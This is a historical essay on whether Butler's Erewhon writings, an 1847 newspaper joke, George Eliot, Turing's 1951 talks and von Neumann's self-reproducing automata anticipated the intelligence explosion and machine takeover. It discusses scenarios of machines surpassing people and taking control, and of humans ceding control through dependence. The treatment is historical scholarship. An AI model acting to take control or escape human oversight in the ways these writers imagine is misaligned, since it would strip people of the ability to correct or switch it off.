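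The Erewhonian who wrote the treatise in Butler's *Erewhon* also argues that a new kind of mind might arise in machines, as different from ours as an animal's is from a vegetable's. Consciousness arose on Earth, though nobody who saw the planet as a hot ball with a cooling crust would have guessed that it could. Machines could still develop it even though they have little now, since a mollusc hasn't much either. The writer asks what machines might become in another twenty million years, if conscious life has had twenty million and machines have come this far in one thousand. In the book, one locomotive can warn another only if the second one's driver hears it, but machines may one day hear for themselves and have "a speech as intricate as our own".

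He also explains why people would let this happen. The population has grown because of steam power, so giving it up suddenly would bring anarchy and hunger. The change will be too gradual to shock anyone's pride, and the machines' interests and ours will never clash openly enough to cause a battle. Machines will compete only among themselves, with people as their agents. This is the best part of the argument, because it would work even if machines were neither alive nor conscious. It requires only that people keep choosing the more useful machine and soon become too numerous to live without it.

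### Where machines make machines

Butler's 1863 letter contradicts itself on machine reproduction. He first writes that this "will remain always in our hands". A few lines later he allows that machines may one day develop reproductive organs, since people would like them to. He also observes that machinery is already "employed in begetting machinery", often "after its own kind".

The observation was correct but not new. Victorian workshops used machine tools to cut the parts of other machine tools. In an 1844 novel, Benjamin Disraeli, the future prime minister, called the sight of "machines making machines" in Manchester the "mystery of mysteries". *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, Taylor and Dorin's history of the idea of evolving machines, quotes the passage.

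The treatise in *Erewhon* turns the point into an argument against the objection that machines cannot be alive because they do not reproduce. It replies that other machines have produced nearly all of them. No steam engine gives birth to a small steam engine, but special machines make each of its parts, and assembly is a separate department of the same reproductive system. Bees help plants to reproduce, and only some of the ants in a colony breed, so reproduction can belong to a whole group rather than to an individual. This is a good reply, and it describes a factory fairly well.

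Butler fails the second part of the four-part test, which requires machines to design better machines, not just make them. He comes closest to Good's idea when he describes the labour, time and thought that people spend on "making machines breed better and better", with apparently "no limits to the results of accumulated improvements". People do all the thinking in that sentence. Racehorse breeders produce faster horses in the same way, but the horses never become any better at breeding horses.

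Butler fails the third part too, though less simply. In the letter he contrasts the speed of machines with the slowness of animals, but this contrast does not imply that either is speeding up. In *Erewhon* the improvements pile up without limit, but Butler does not suggest that each one makes the next come sooner. He does describe a kind of loop that runs through people, in which machines allow the population to grow and more people then spend their lives tending and developing machines. He treats this loop as a tightening trap rather than an accelerating process.

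Butler came closest to describing a self-accelerating loop in an article that rejected the idea of a machine takeover. "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly "drunken night thoughts") appeared in the *Press* on 29 July 1865. Its narrator, who has had a glass of hot whisky and feels prophetic, explains that machines are extra limbs. An ape picked up a stick, the hand gave the mind more to work on, and the improved creature went on to add further limbs, up to the railway train, a "seven-leagued foot" that five hundred people may own at once. He says that humans would long ago have become as fixed in their ways as ants without these limbs, and that the change in human powers is now "greater and greater" every century. When Butler reused the idea in *Erewhon*, he described civilisation and mechanical progress as "each developing and being developed by the other". This feedback makes him a respectable forerunner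 of the singularity in the sense of accelerating change, although in his version it is people who grow more powerful.

Butler does better on the other two parts of the test. The self-acting power in the letter is only a counterpart of intellect, so machines that have it need not be cleverer than people, but the new kind of mind in *Erewhon* probably would be. Loss of control is his real subject, and he saw that people might give it up by agreeing to each step. Even so, the Erewhonians read the treatise, act on it and win. On Merton's scale, this is an adumbration of the intelligence explosion. It is much closer to the modern idea as an account of how a society could come to depend on machines too heavily to switch them off.

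### "Without a particle of serious meaning"

Some of the novel's reviewers thought that Butler was making fun of Darwin. About six weeks after publication, he wrote to Darwin to deny it. In the letter (*From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*), he called the idea that machines were about to supplant the human race an "obviously absurd theory". He said he had first developed it "for mere fun" and "without a particle of serious meaning", and had later put it in the novel to show how easily a writer with a little ingenuity could defend an absurd proposition.

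His target, he said, was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), by Bishop Joseph Butler, who was not a relative. The bishop had argued from likenesses between the order of nature and God's government in the Bible that both came from the same author. The joke would then be that if likenesses can prove that, they can also prove that a steam engine is a living thing. Butler gave Darwin several reasons for having kept the target secret. The book already contained as much heresy as it could bear, an explanation would have made the argument less plausible, and people enjoy a puzzle. He compared his method to that of the advertisers who had painted "Who is Griffiths?" on walls. (Griffiths made safes.)

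That summer he published a shorter version in the *Preface to Second Edition* of *Erewhon*. He wrote that few things would be more distasteful to him than laughing at Darwin, and he described the machine chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy". He still would not name the book he had in mind, though he was surprised that no reviewer had guessed it.

There are reasons to be careful with this account. Butler admired Darwin, who had praised his writing in 1865, and was anxious not to offend him. The easiest way to show that he had not been mocking Darwin was to name another target, and the bishop was a fairly safe one because he had been dead for more than a century. The bishop may well have been an afterthought, at least as the target of the original joke. Nothing in the letter of 1863 points to him, and Butler himself claimed to have had the *Analogy* in mind only for the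 novel. The choice was still not entirely tactful, since Darwin had quoted the *Analogy* at the front of the second edition of the *Origin*.

Butler later had doubts about the preface as well. In his 1901 *Preface to the Revised Edition*, he said he was not particularly proud of the earlier one, and that an inexperienced writer whose head has been turned by success "is not to be trusted with a preface". But he did not say which part he regretted or withdraw his explanation of the machines.

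Even without the letter to Darwin, there would be a strong case that Butler was joking, because the signs are already there in 1863, when he had nobody to placate. A man seriously warning his species would not normally remark that "flirtation, courtship, and matrimony" between steam engines still seem very remote, or claim that eating animals has, on the whole, made them happier and then expect the same kindness from the machines. Butler took part of his list of the sorrows that machines will never feel from Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech, and he ended by presenting the whole subject "gratis" to the local Philosophical Society.

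Butler also liked to write in character. He told Darwin in 1865 that he had "assumed another character" for a later letter in the quarrel with the supposed bishop, because people whose opinion he respected had criticised the first. He was willing to argue against himself, too. On 1 July 1865 a London paper, the *Reasoner*, printed an enlarged version of "Darwin Among the Machines". Four weeks later the *Press* printed "Lucubratio Ebria", in which Butler wrote that it was "a mistake" to expect the machines to triumph, and attributed the mistake to "a previous correspondent of this paper", meaning himself. He is unlikely to have published both if he truly feared enslavement by machines.

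The clearest sign that the treatise against machines in *Erewhon* does not give Butler's own view comes near its end, where its fictional writer explains why he wants the machines destroyed. The thought that anything could surpass his race horrifies him as much as the thought that his ancestors were not human. He would lose all self-respect if he believed that even one of them, a million years ago, had been another kind of being. Readers in 1872, a year after Darwin's *Descent of Man*, would have recognised a standard complaint against Darwin. The machine-breaker rejects both past and future evolution. Butler firmly believed in evolution at the time, so he can't have shared this reason.

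Butler's writing about machines was also more than "mere fun." Few writers rewrite a joke twice over nine years, and in 1901 he was still fairly well satisfied with the parts of the book he had rewritten most often. By his own account, the view of machines in the second *Press* article led to *Life and Habit* (1877), in which he argued in earnest that heredity is a kind of unconscious memory and that living things have shaped their own organs through need and habit. If a machine is a limb that we make and keep outside the body, our natural limbs may likewise be machines that our ancestors made. He still thought this theory "quite sound" in 1901.

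Butler took the likeness between machines and organisms seriously for much of his life, but his serious version counts against a takeover. If machines are part of us, they can no more replace us than our hands can. It seems right to believe what he told Darwin about the takeover, but to keep some doubt about what he said of the bishop.

### Readers who took it seriously anyway

The prophetic reading of Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* is almost as old as the book. American Heritage's *1873 one hundred and twenty five years ago* recalls an interviewer who wondered that year whether Butler was really "far wrong", and wrote that machines might end by employing "mannery" as men now employ machinery. The pun suggests that the interviewer, like Butler, was at least half joking.

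A philosopher can judge Butler's arguments without knowing whether he meant them seriously, since appearing in a comic novel makes them no better or worse. Atmore (2014) takes this approach in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, remarking that it is moot how seriously Butler expected readers to take the chapters and that very little in his own essay depends on the answer. He finds eight lines of argument for the danger from machines and one reply. One of the eight is that sensation comes down to physical operations in the brain, so a machine that performs suitable operations could in principle be conscious. Atmore identifies this with "Strong AI", the modern philosophical position that a suitably organised machine would really have a mind.

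Even so, Atmore has to appeal to satire again to make sense of the text. In one argument, a potato in a dark cellar has "low cunning" because it grows toward the light, and he reads this as a deliberate reduction to absurdity. Two other arguments contradict each other. In the first, machines have something like free will, since an engine may turn "churlish" and refuse to work if people neglect it. In the second, not even people have free will, because past causes fix everything they do. A writer setting out his own theory would have had to choose between them, but a satirist could use both to show how many plausible things one can say for an absurd conclusion.

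The historian of technology George Dyson went further in 1997 and took Butler's title for his own book, *Darwin among the Machines*, about the growth of intelligence in networks of machines. Dyson needed Butler's idea that machines evolve together, as a population, and for that purpose Butler's sincerity matters little.

Historians can go wrong by treating the novel's arguments as Butler's own opinions. Taylor and Dorin report, for example, that Butler "was concerned" that machines would make people's powers so equal that the human body would degenerate. In the novel, this worry belongs to the Erewhonian who answers the treatise and defends the machines as limbs. If Butler held every view his characters express, he believed both that machines are our rivals and that they are parts of our bodies. Taylor and Dorin fairly note that he wrestled with the subject throughout his career, but novelists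 often do this by giving each side to a different speaker.

### Two shorter jokes

A sentence from 1847 comes closer to Good than anything in Butler. It appeared in the *Primitive Expounder*, a religious paper from Michigan that AccessGenealogy lists as an organ of the Universalist Church. Under the mock-excited announcement that "we can now have our thinking done for us by machinery", the paper repeated a story from the editor of a school journal. On his way to Cincinnati, the editor had met a man promoting a calculating machine that would do away with the labour of thinking. When turned, the machine added, subtracted, multiplied and divided correctly, and the operator promised it was equally good at higher mathematics. The editor thought such machines would do incalculable harm in schools.

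In the remark that later writers quote, the *Expounder*'s writer then asked whether such machines, once people had brought them to greater perfection, might "think of a plan to remedy all their own defects" and afterwards "grind out ideas beyond the ken of mortal mind!"

People improve the machine up to a certain point, the machine then improves itself, and its ideas become too advanced for humans to understand. This matches the first two parts of the test and much of the fourth, in the right order. The third is missing because a single plan removes *all* the defects, so a second round would have nothing to improve.

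The tone is clearly joking. "Grind" refers to the crank, which a pupil would turn to get an answer without thinking, and the humor comes from the gap between a box that does sums and a mind beyond our own. The writer appears to be teasing both the salesman, who had oversold the machine, and the editor, who was alarmed by it. Judged by content alone, the sentence would count as an anticipation of Good. But Merton also asked whether an author had followed the idea up, and this writer did not pursue it beyond that sentence.

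George Eliot devoted a chapter of her last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), to the idea. The chapter's title, "Shadows of the Coming Race", alludes to Edward Bulwer-Lytton's novel *The Coming Race* (1871). Butler was annoyed that people had attributed the success of *Erewhon* to that of Bulwer-Lytton's novel. Eliot's chapter is a comic dialogue in which Trost (German for "comfort"), a cheerful friend of the fictional scholar Theophrastus, assures him that machines will soon do all the unpleasant work. Theophrastus has seen a machine at the Bank of England that weighs gold coins and throws out the light ones, and has heard of another "for drawing the right conclusion". No doubt, he says, someone will improve it into "an automaton for finding true premises".

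Trost replies, much as Butler had in 1865, that machines are extensions of the human body and depend on us. Theophrastus is less sure, because if machines need less and less tending, they might eventually evolve "self-supply, self-repair, and reproduction" and do all the planet's work better than we do, without our noisy complaints. He imagines a parliament of machines with excellent manners. The machines eventually replace people and debate silently, with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence".

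Eliot's work satisfies the first and fourth parts of the test. Her machines evolve and reproduce, but they do not design their successors, and their evolution does not speed up. Butler thought Eliot had copied *Erewhon*, though Taylor and Dorin consider the truth more complicated.

Eliot also put a disclaimer in the scene. Theophrastus defends his vision as well argued from its premises, and Trost angrily asks whose premises they are. Theophrastus answers that they seem to be flying about in the air like germs. Taylor and Dorin quote this remark and conclude that such topics were in the air by then. But Theophrastus immediately adds that "nobody really holds them", and that they are as far from real belief as "walking on the head for a show" is from running to catch a train. His answer is good evidence both that educated Victorians talked about machines replacing people and that Eliot did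 not expect many of them to believe it.

### When a joke counts as anticipation

A satirist can state an idea precisely without claiming that it is true. The sentence "machines will rule over us" means the same thing in a sermon, a parody or an actor's lines, but only the preacher is asserting it. So whether a joke counts as evidence depends on what a historian is using it to prove.

If the claim is only that someone had thought of an idea by a certain date, a joke is as good evidence as a serious work. Patent law works in roughly the same way, since an earlier publication can defeat a claim to a new invention if it describes the invention fully enough for a skilled reader to make it, whether or not its author thought it worth making. By this standard, Butler anticipated the gradual kind of machine takeover, because he worked out its causes and answered several objections. The writer in the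 *Expounder* had a sharper idea but gave no reasons for it.

Butler could influence later writers even if he was joking. E. M. Forster acknowledged Butler's influence on his work, which included "The Machine Stops" (1909), a story about people who decline because machines do everything for them. Turing mentioned *Erewhon* in a 1951 talk.

People can only predict or warn intentionally, so Skinner's principle applies fully to both acts. Butler could have recognised "showing how easy it is to be plausible" as a description of what he was doing in *Erewhon*, since he told Darwin nearly the same thing, but by his own account he would have rejected "warning humanity about machines".

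Butler's kind of satire is especially easy to mistake for prophecy. He was making fun of plausible reasoning, so he had to reason as plausibly as he could and rely on his readers to find the conclusion absurd enough to go back and look for the mistake. Readers who don't find it absurd have no reason to look. In 1872 an engine with "a speech as intricate as our own" was a comic exaggeration, but the idea has lost most of the absurdity that marked it as a joke, now that more than a billion people use AI, often through conversation.

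Some recent articles present Butler as a prophet. The Marginalian (2022) placed him "a century and a half ahead of his time", and TechSpot's *In 1863, one man warned us about AI* referred to his "prescient warnings". Burden et al. (2023) more carefully listed his letter, with *Frankenstein* and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, as an early expression of concerns that the study of AI alignment has since refined. Seth Bullock, writing about Charles Babbage and other early work on thinking machines, warned that reading the past through modern lenses "risks doing violence to the attitudes" of the people involved. When the writer is a satirist, his attitude is the first thing such a reading misses.

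The fullest example is Benj Edwards's January 2025 article for the technology site Ars Technica, written after an AI policy researcher shared Butler's letter on social media. Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom* reproduces a long extract. Edwards wrote that the letter "warned" of the dangers of mechanical evolution, and that it may be the first published argument for stopping technical progress to keep machines from dominating people. The second claim may well be right, since the letter does make that argument, whatever Butler thought of it. Edwards also wrote that Butler "later came to publicly embrace his position". Butler did acknowledge the letter as his own, but he called the position a mistake in 1865 and an example of the misuse of analogy in 1872.

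The extract quotes Butler's comparison between people and domestic animals, but an ellipsis replaces his joke about meat-eating making animals happier. The extract also omits the courting steam engines, which a Slashdot reader supplied in the comments. When the *Press* itself reprinted Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* in 1935, it kept the meat-eating joke and the steam engines but cut the passage about people becoming the inferior race.

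## Turing's 1951 talks: forecast or irony

Alan Turing cited Butler's *Erewhon* when he predicted that machines would take control, so readers have asked whether he was joking, as they have with Butler. But Turing knew far more about machines than Butler did. In 1936 he had described a universal machine, a single device that can do the work of any other calculating machine once it has the right instructions. By 1951 he was deputy director of the computing laboratory at Manchester University, which had one of the world's few working electronic computers. Later writers quote from two talks he wrote at about that time.

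### The pig, the rat and our feeble powers

Most of *Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951) is a sober argument. Turing reasoned that a digital computer with enough speed and storage can imitate any other calculating machine, so if the brain is a machine whose behaviour one could in principle calculate, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. He admitted that critics could reasonably challenge this, and that nobody knew how to write the program. He compared the task to writing a treatise on family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island without enough paper. Still, he thought that by the end of the century a machine would probably be able to answer typed questions so well that it would be extremely hard to tell from a man.

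Near the end of the talk, Turing turned from the "rational arguments" to the "irrational" ones. He said many people oppose the idea of a thinking machine simply because they do not like it. Among the unpleasant possibilities he listed was that a machine might be cleverer than its makers, "and then where should we be?" Perhaps people could keep such machines under control by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but he thought the human race would still find the experience humbling. He added that the pig or the rat might also supersede us, but we have lived with both for so long, without their growing much cleverer, that we no longer worry about it. He considered the danger from machines much closer. If it came at all, he said, it would almost certainly come "within the next millennium", which he called "remote but not astronomically remote".

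Turing's comparison with the pig and the rat is funny, but it also supports his argument, because we already accept that we could be overtaken and ignore the possibility only because evolution is slow. Machines might develop faster. His time scale is looser than it sounds, since he set an outer limit of about a thousand years on something that might never happen and did not say when it was most likely.

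Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, went further. Most of this talk describes how a machine might learn from experience, and the prediction comes in the last paragraph:

1. Assume, "for the sake of argument", that thinking machines are a genuine possibility.
2. Building them would meet great opposition, from religion and from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs.
3. The intellectuals would probably be wrong to worry, because they would have plenty to do in trying to keep up with the machines.
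4. Once machine thinking had started, it would probably "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers".
5. The machines would not die, and they could talk to each other "to sharpen their wits".
6. "At some stage therefore" we should have to expect them to take control, as in *Erewhon*.

In the third step, Turing makes fun of the intellectuals. The joke is sharper in his own typescript, where they would be busy "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say". The typist's copy omitted those words, which someone later added by hand, and a 1996 reprint lacks them.

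The last step does not follow without a further assumption, such as that the cleverest beings always end up in charge. Turing did not say why the machines would want control or how they would get it. The reference to *Erewhon* partly fills this gap, because in Butler's version people gradually give up control as they come to depend on machines. But Butler's machines take much longer than Turing's. Turing's "not take long" counts from when machines begin to think, and this talk gives no date for that.

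### Who could have heard or read them

The first talk is well documented. Jones (2004) reports in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* that it aired on 15 May 1951 and again on 3 July, as the third of five talks by British computer pioneers. The series ran on the Third Programme, a BBC radio service for serious music, literature and ideas, where a single programme drew about 90,000 listeners by a 1949 estimate. Speakers in the series repeatedly reassured listeners that the work was not leading to "electronic brains", but Turing did not.

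No recording of the talks survives, so we can't check his voice for irony. His mother, Sara Turing, heard one of the talks at his house. In *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery* (2012), a chapter from a new edition of her 1959 biography of him, she recalled that he refused to listen with her but "plucked up courage" to hear the repeat. She mentioned no jokes in the talk, only that people generally thought he had put his case very clearly.

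Two men who responded early also took Turing at his word. Martin Armstrong, who reviewed the talk in the BBC's weekly *The Listener*, disliked the idea of a thinking machine because he thought it misused the word "think", but said it did not frighten him. Christopher Strachey, a schoolteacher who later became a leading theorist of programming, wrote to Turing at once that the talk was "most stimulating" and that he suspected many people would find it provocative. Both were responding to Turing's main thesis, so their comments do not settle what he meant by the pig and the rat.

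This talk did not appear in print until 1999, so before 1965 people could know the pig-and-rat passage only if they had heard the broadcast, seen a script or talked to someone who had.

It is less clear whether the second talk, *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951), was broadcast, so it may have reached a large audience or only a roomful of people. Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, a collection of Turing's main papers, says that Turing gave it on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. His source is the mathematician Peter Hilton, a regular on the panel, who was interviewed fifty years later, in 2001. The archive of King's College, Cambridge, which holds the typescript, catalogues it as a lecture to the '51 Society and dates it only to about 1951. Copeland's 1999 edition was titled "A Lecture and Two Radio Broadcasts", and the broadcasts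 were evidently the May talk and a panel discussion of January 1952, which leaves the second talk as the lecture. Jones does not mention a broadcast of it either. However, Copeland printed the talk with the BBC's permission, which he would hardly have needed for a private lecture.

Sara Turing printed the second talk, with some errors, in her 1959 biography of her son, so anyone could have read the prediction about machines taking control six years before Good published his paper. Good was already lecturing on his own idea in 1959, and there is no sign that he took it from the biography. He had worked with Turing during the war and could have heard such thoughts from him in conversation, which would leave no trace in print.

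### Comic strip, mockery or satire

Copeland, an admirer, made the harshest comment on these passages when he called the vision of machines taking control "now hackneyed" and wrote that "no doubt this is comic-strip stuff". He was complaining that the images had become clichés by 2004. In his next sentence, which begins with "Nevertheless", he wrote that they show Turing's "profound grasp" of what the universal machine could do, at a time when the only computers were tiny and could manage only simple tasks. Some readers have taken Copeland's comment to mean that Turing was not being serious, but Copeland did not say that Turing was joking and gave no evidence about tone.

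In *Mocking AI Panic* (2015), Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher who has often written with Copeland, argues that Turing was at least partly joking. She notes that newspapers in the 1940s had warned that "the controlled monster" could become "the monster in control" and reduce people to "degenerate serfs". She thinks Turing, following Butler, was making fun of this panic, and cites the dry comparison with pigs and rats and the suggestion about turning off the power. She calls his response "gentle mockery" with "a serious edge". The serious part is that he thought people were machines too, refused to offer any comfort, and seemed almost to welcome the humbling of the human race.

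The 2018 Oxford University Press blog post *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* goes further, claiming that Turing satirised both the optimists and the pessimists and signalled his irony by citing *Erewhon*. The post then quotes the passage about the pig and the rat as if it came next, but that passage is from the other talk, which does not mention *Erewhon*. Proudfoot's article also runs the talks together, linking the time scale of a millennium to the sentence about machines taking control with the words "And then, he said". Turing gave the rough date in one talk and mentioned the takeover in the other, so neither talk dates a takeover.

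The mention of *Erewhon* is also weaker evidence of irony than the post suggests. Turing had listed Butler's three machine chapters in the bibliography of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), published in *Mind*, beside works by the logicians Alonzo Church and Kurt Gödel. His mother thought the novel, a favourite of his, might have started him thinking about building an intelligent machine. He could enjoy the book as satire and still find a good argument in it.

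Proudfoot is surely right that Turing was having fun. His friend Robin Gandy, a logician, remembered him reading parts of the 1950 paper aloud "always with a smile, sometimes with a giggle". But Gandy also called the paper "propaganda", meant to persuade people that computers could behave intelligently. Turing's jokes were part of that effort, so they are poor evidence that he doubted what he was arguing.

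Bernardo Gonçalves, a scholar of Turing's work, built on this point in 2023. He reads the talks as satire, which he defines as irony with a point, and thinks that Turing aimed it at intellectuals who were guarding their own status. In his view, Turing truly believed that such machines were possible. His main evidence is that Turing made the same argument every year from 1947 to 1951:

| Year | Setting | What Turing said | First in print |
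|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Lecture to the London Mathematical Society | The "masters" who program computers may resist being replaced, and defend themselves with "well chosen gibberish" | 1986 |
| 1948 | Report for the National Physical Laboratory | People are unwilling to admit that they could have intellectual rivals, and intellectuals "have more to lose" | After his death in 1954 |
| 1949 | Remarks to *The Times* | Machines may enter every field of the human intellect and "eventually compete on equal terms" | 1949 |
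| 1950 | Paper in *Mind* | People, especially intellectuals, want to believe that humans are superior and cannot lose their "commanding position" | 1950 |
| 1951 | The two talks | Intellectuals fear for their jobs, and machines may overtake everyone | 1959 and 1999 |

When Turing teased intellectuals about their jobs, he had particular colleagues to tease. In 1946 the physicist Douglas Hartree wrote to *The Times* to attack the phrase "electronic brain". The director of the National Physical Laboratory, where Turing then worked, supported Hartree, writing that the new machines would "in no way replace thought". Turing made his remark about gibberish three months later, in a lecture to mathematicians. In 1951 Hartree opened the BBC series by telling listeners that a computer only carries out its instructions "literally and blindly".

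Turing had already made the same comparison, without the pig and the rat, in his 1948 technical report to his employer. He wrote there that some other animal species might supersede us, and that the "theoretical possibility is indisputable". The version in the talk therefore cannot be only a parody of newspaper panic, because it repeats a point he had made seriously, in a more entertaining way.

However, the pattern Gonçalves identifies is a recurring claim that machines could rival people, usually with an attack on the motives of those who deny it. The prediction that machines will take control appears only in the second talk. There is much less evidence for Gonçalves's further suggestion that Turing hoped for a society in which individuals would bring up their own learning machines and power would be more evenly spread. Turing did imagine proud owners repeating the funny things their machines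 had said that morning, but this does not amount to a political programme.

Of the three accounts, Gonçalves's explains the most, because it covers both the jokes and the persistence. He and Proudfoot both think that Turing was mocking other people's reactions to intelligent machines, and they differ mainly over whose reactions he had in mind.

### Do machines that sharpen their wits design better machines?

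Both talks easily meet the first part of the four-part test, since they describe machines surpassing human intellect. The second talk also meets the fourth part, because the machines take control. In the first talk, Turing left open whether people could keep machines subservient, but he warned that "we must not always expect to know what the computer is going to do".

The second part, machines designing better machines, is harder to find in the talk. Machines that talk "to sharpen their wits" are learning from each other, much as two chess players improve by practising together without designing a better player. Turing was describing education rather than engineering, which fits the rest of the talk. In his scheme, a human mechanic builds the machine and keeps it running, and a schoolmaster teaches it with two keys that stand for pleasure and pain. The machine records everything it has done,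 with indexes that let it look up how similar choices turned out.

One detail comes closer to describing self-improvement. When past results conflict, the machine needs a rule for choosing. At first a crude rule will do, such as counting how many results favour each side. But Turing expected that at "a very late stage of education" the machine would have investigated the question for itself and perhaps found a highly sophisticated rule. It would then have improved how it learned as well as adding to what it knew.

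The talks do not meet the test, because they do not describe a machine that works out how to make a more capable one. Under Turing's own theory, a machine that changes its instructions as it learns does become a different machine, and Copeland describes a learning machine as one that successively "mutates" from one Turing machine into another. On that view, the line between learning and designing a successor is thin. But a machine that merely memorised a chess opening would also become a different machine if doing so changed its instructions, and nobody would call that designing a better one.

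Turing's earlier work has more of what the 1951 talks lack. In his London lecture, *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947* (Turing, 1947), he said that the calculator would in time take over the functions of its "masters", who wrote its programs. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he wrote that a machine could help to make up its own programs, predict the effects of changes to its own structure, and modify its programs to achieve some purpose more effectively. He called these "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams". Gonçalves applies that phrase to a whole list of human abilities, from kindness to enjoying strawberries and cream, but in the paper it directly follows the sentences about self-modification. This goes at least halfway to meeting the second part of the test, since the machine is redesigning its own software.

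The third part, in which each round of improvement speeds the next, is missing from the talks. "Not take long" describes a fast process, but not necessarily an accelerating one. The 1950 paper again comes closer. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges says in *The Turing Test, 1950*, part of The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook, that Turing imagined machine intelligence taking off once it reached a "critical mass". The passage compares minds to atomic piles. Most minds, when given an idea, produce on average less than one in reply, so the reaction dies out. A few minds are "supercritical", and one idea sets off a whole theory. Turing asked whether a machine could be made supercritical too.

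Yudkowsky later used the same picture of a chain reaction, with the same threshold of one, for the intelligence explosion. But Turing's chain reaction produces ideas, not the improvements in the mind itself that Yudkowsky describes. A supercritical mathematician produces many ideas without becoming a better mathematician each time. Turing did not say whether a machine's ideas would be about building cleverer machines.

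On Merton's scale, the two talks are an adumbration of Good's idea, though an unusually direct one about superhuman machines and loss of control. The 1950 paper is closer to an anticipation. Its self-modifying programs and chain reaction, combined with the takeover described in the 1951 talks, would look very much like Good's argument. But Turing never combined them in one place, and a historian who does it for him is retrofitting. This is a much smaller leap than reading an intelligence explosion into von Neumann's conversation with Ulam, and Good, who knew Turing, may well have made it himself.

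### What holds whatever the tone

Turing said in the first person, in the serious parts of both talks, that he believed machines could think as well as people, so the evidence for this belief does not depend on how anyone reads the jokes. In the second talk, he asked the audience to assume "for the sake of argument" that thinking machines were possible, but this was a courtesy to sceptics, since he had already told them that machines could be built to "simulate the behaviour of the human mind very closely". In the first talk, he refused to say that any particular human characteristic was impossible to imitate, "for I believe that no such bounds can be set".

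Turing's remarks about the consequences of machine thinking are nearly all conditional. He says that if machines can think, they might outthink us, and that if machine thinking starts, it will probably move fast. He could make fun of people who dread these consequences and still believe that they follow. The irony would undermine the prediction only if Turing was mocking the idea that cleverer machines could overtake us, and neither Proudfoot nor Gonçalves claims that he was.

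It is less clear how likely Turing thought a takeover was, or how soon he thought it might come. Even his dates for much smaller achievements varied. In May 1951 he expected a machine to imitate a man convincingly by the end of the century, but in January 1952 he said it would be at least a hundred years before one passed his test.

It is also unclear whether Turing meant to warn anybody. He called the prospect a "danger" and said that it "can give us anxiety", but the only precaution he mentioned was turning off the power, and he thought we would feel humbled even then. He may have regretted that or thought it would do us good.

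## Technical papers and stories in which machines improve machines

Turing's machines learned from experience and from each other, but none of them built a better machine. A little earlier, in the late 1940s, von Neumann had begun a general theory of automata, a term he used for both computers and nervous systems. One of his questions was whether a machine could build another as complicated as itself, or more so. His answer is much better evidence of his views on machines than the singularity remark that Ulam reported.

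Von Neumann presented an early version at a symposium in September 1948 and published it in 1951. He gave a fuller version in five lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. The lectures were published only after his death, in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966), which the logician Arthur Burks edited and completed.

### The constructor, the copier and the tape

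Von Neumann began with two beliefs that seem obvious but contradict each other. The first, drawn from factories, is that each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, and in general a machine that builds another would seem to need a complete description of it, as well as rules for doing the work. The second is that living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves and, over many generations, have given rise to far more elaborate ones.

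To see which belief holds for machines, von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a large container with an unlimited supply of loose parts of about a dozen kinds. Burks pieced together a list of eight from the notes and memories of people who had heard some earlier talks: four parts that handle signals, a rigid bar, a muscle that contracts when stimulated, and two tools for joining and cutting. Von Neumann ignored fuel and did not ask what the parts were made of. He admitted that this left out half of the problem, perhaps "the more important half".

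The machine works from a tape, which is a chain of bars. A bar sticking out at a joint stands for 1 and a bare joint for 0, and the whole chain holds a coded description of something to build. Three units use it:

1. The constructor reads a description of any machine, picks up the parts and builds that machine, using up the description as it goes.
2. The copier makes copies of a description without acting on it.
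3. The controller runs the other two in the right order, ties the new machine to a copy of its description, and cuts them both loose.

None of these units can reproduce alone. But if the tape describes all three, they build a second set with its own tape, so the machine has reproduced itself.

*From Idea to Reality*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, explains that the machine uses the same tape twice, first as a pattern to copy without interpreting and then as instructions to follow. The tape therefore only has to describe the three units. If it also had to describe itself, that description would have to include a description of itself, and so on, and the tape would be endless.

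Von Neumann then added the plans for an extra device, D, to the tape. If M stands for the three units and φ(X) for a description of X, the process is:

M + φ(M + D) → (M + D) + φ(M + D)

The machine on the left has built a machine that can do everything the original can, and also whatever D does. D can be anything the parts allow, including a powerful computer, so a machine can build something more complicated than itself.

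However, this gain happens only once. The new machine has the same tape as its parent, so it builds another M + D, and so does every machine after it. Complexity can rise again only if something changes the tape. The first machine didn't invent D either, because the plans were on its tape from the start. Von Neumann recognized this, and said that on any reasonable view a description is as complex as the thing it describes.

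### A critical size

Von Neumann concluded that machines with too few parts can make only simpler machines, while those with enough parts can make machines as complicated as themselves or more so. He had no good estimate of the number of parts needed but guessed that it was "large, in the millions". Above this "critical size", he said, "the phenomenon of synthesis, if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each machine producing others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself".

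Von Neumann gave the Illinois lectures sixteen years before Good's paper. His exact words are slightly uncertain because no recording survives. The typescript had gaps, missing words and unintelligible passages, and von Neumann never corrected it. Burks filled it out with two sets of notes taken at the lectures, and sometimes with his own words. He put brackets around passages that were strictly his own. The passage about explosive synthesis is not in brackets, but Burks warned that he had heavily edited much of the unbracketed text too.

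Von Neumann's outline for the lecture survives, and it mentions the "degenerative character" of complication but not an explosion. In the 1948 version, which Muehlhauser quotes in his timeline, von Neumann wrote that machines that "construct higher entities" become possible above a certain minimum level. So the idea is certainly his, and the word "explosive" probably is too, since he used it again in his 1955 essay for *Fortune*. This is a much better record than Ulam's single undated sentence.

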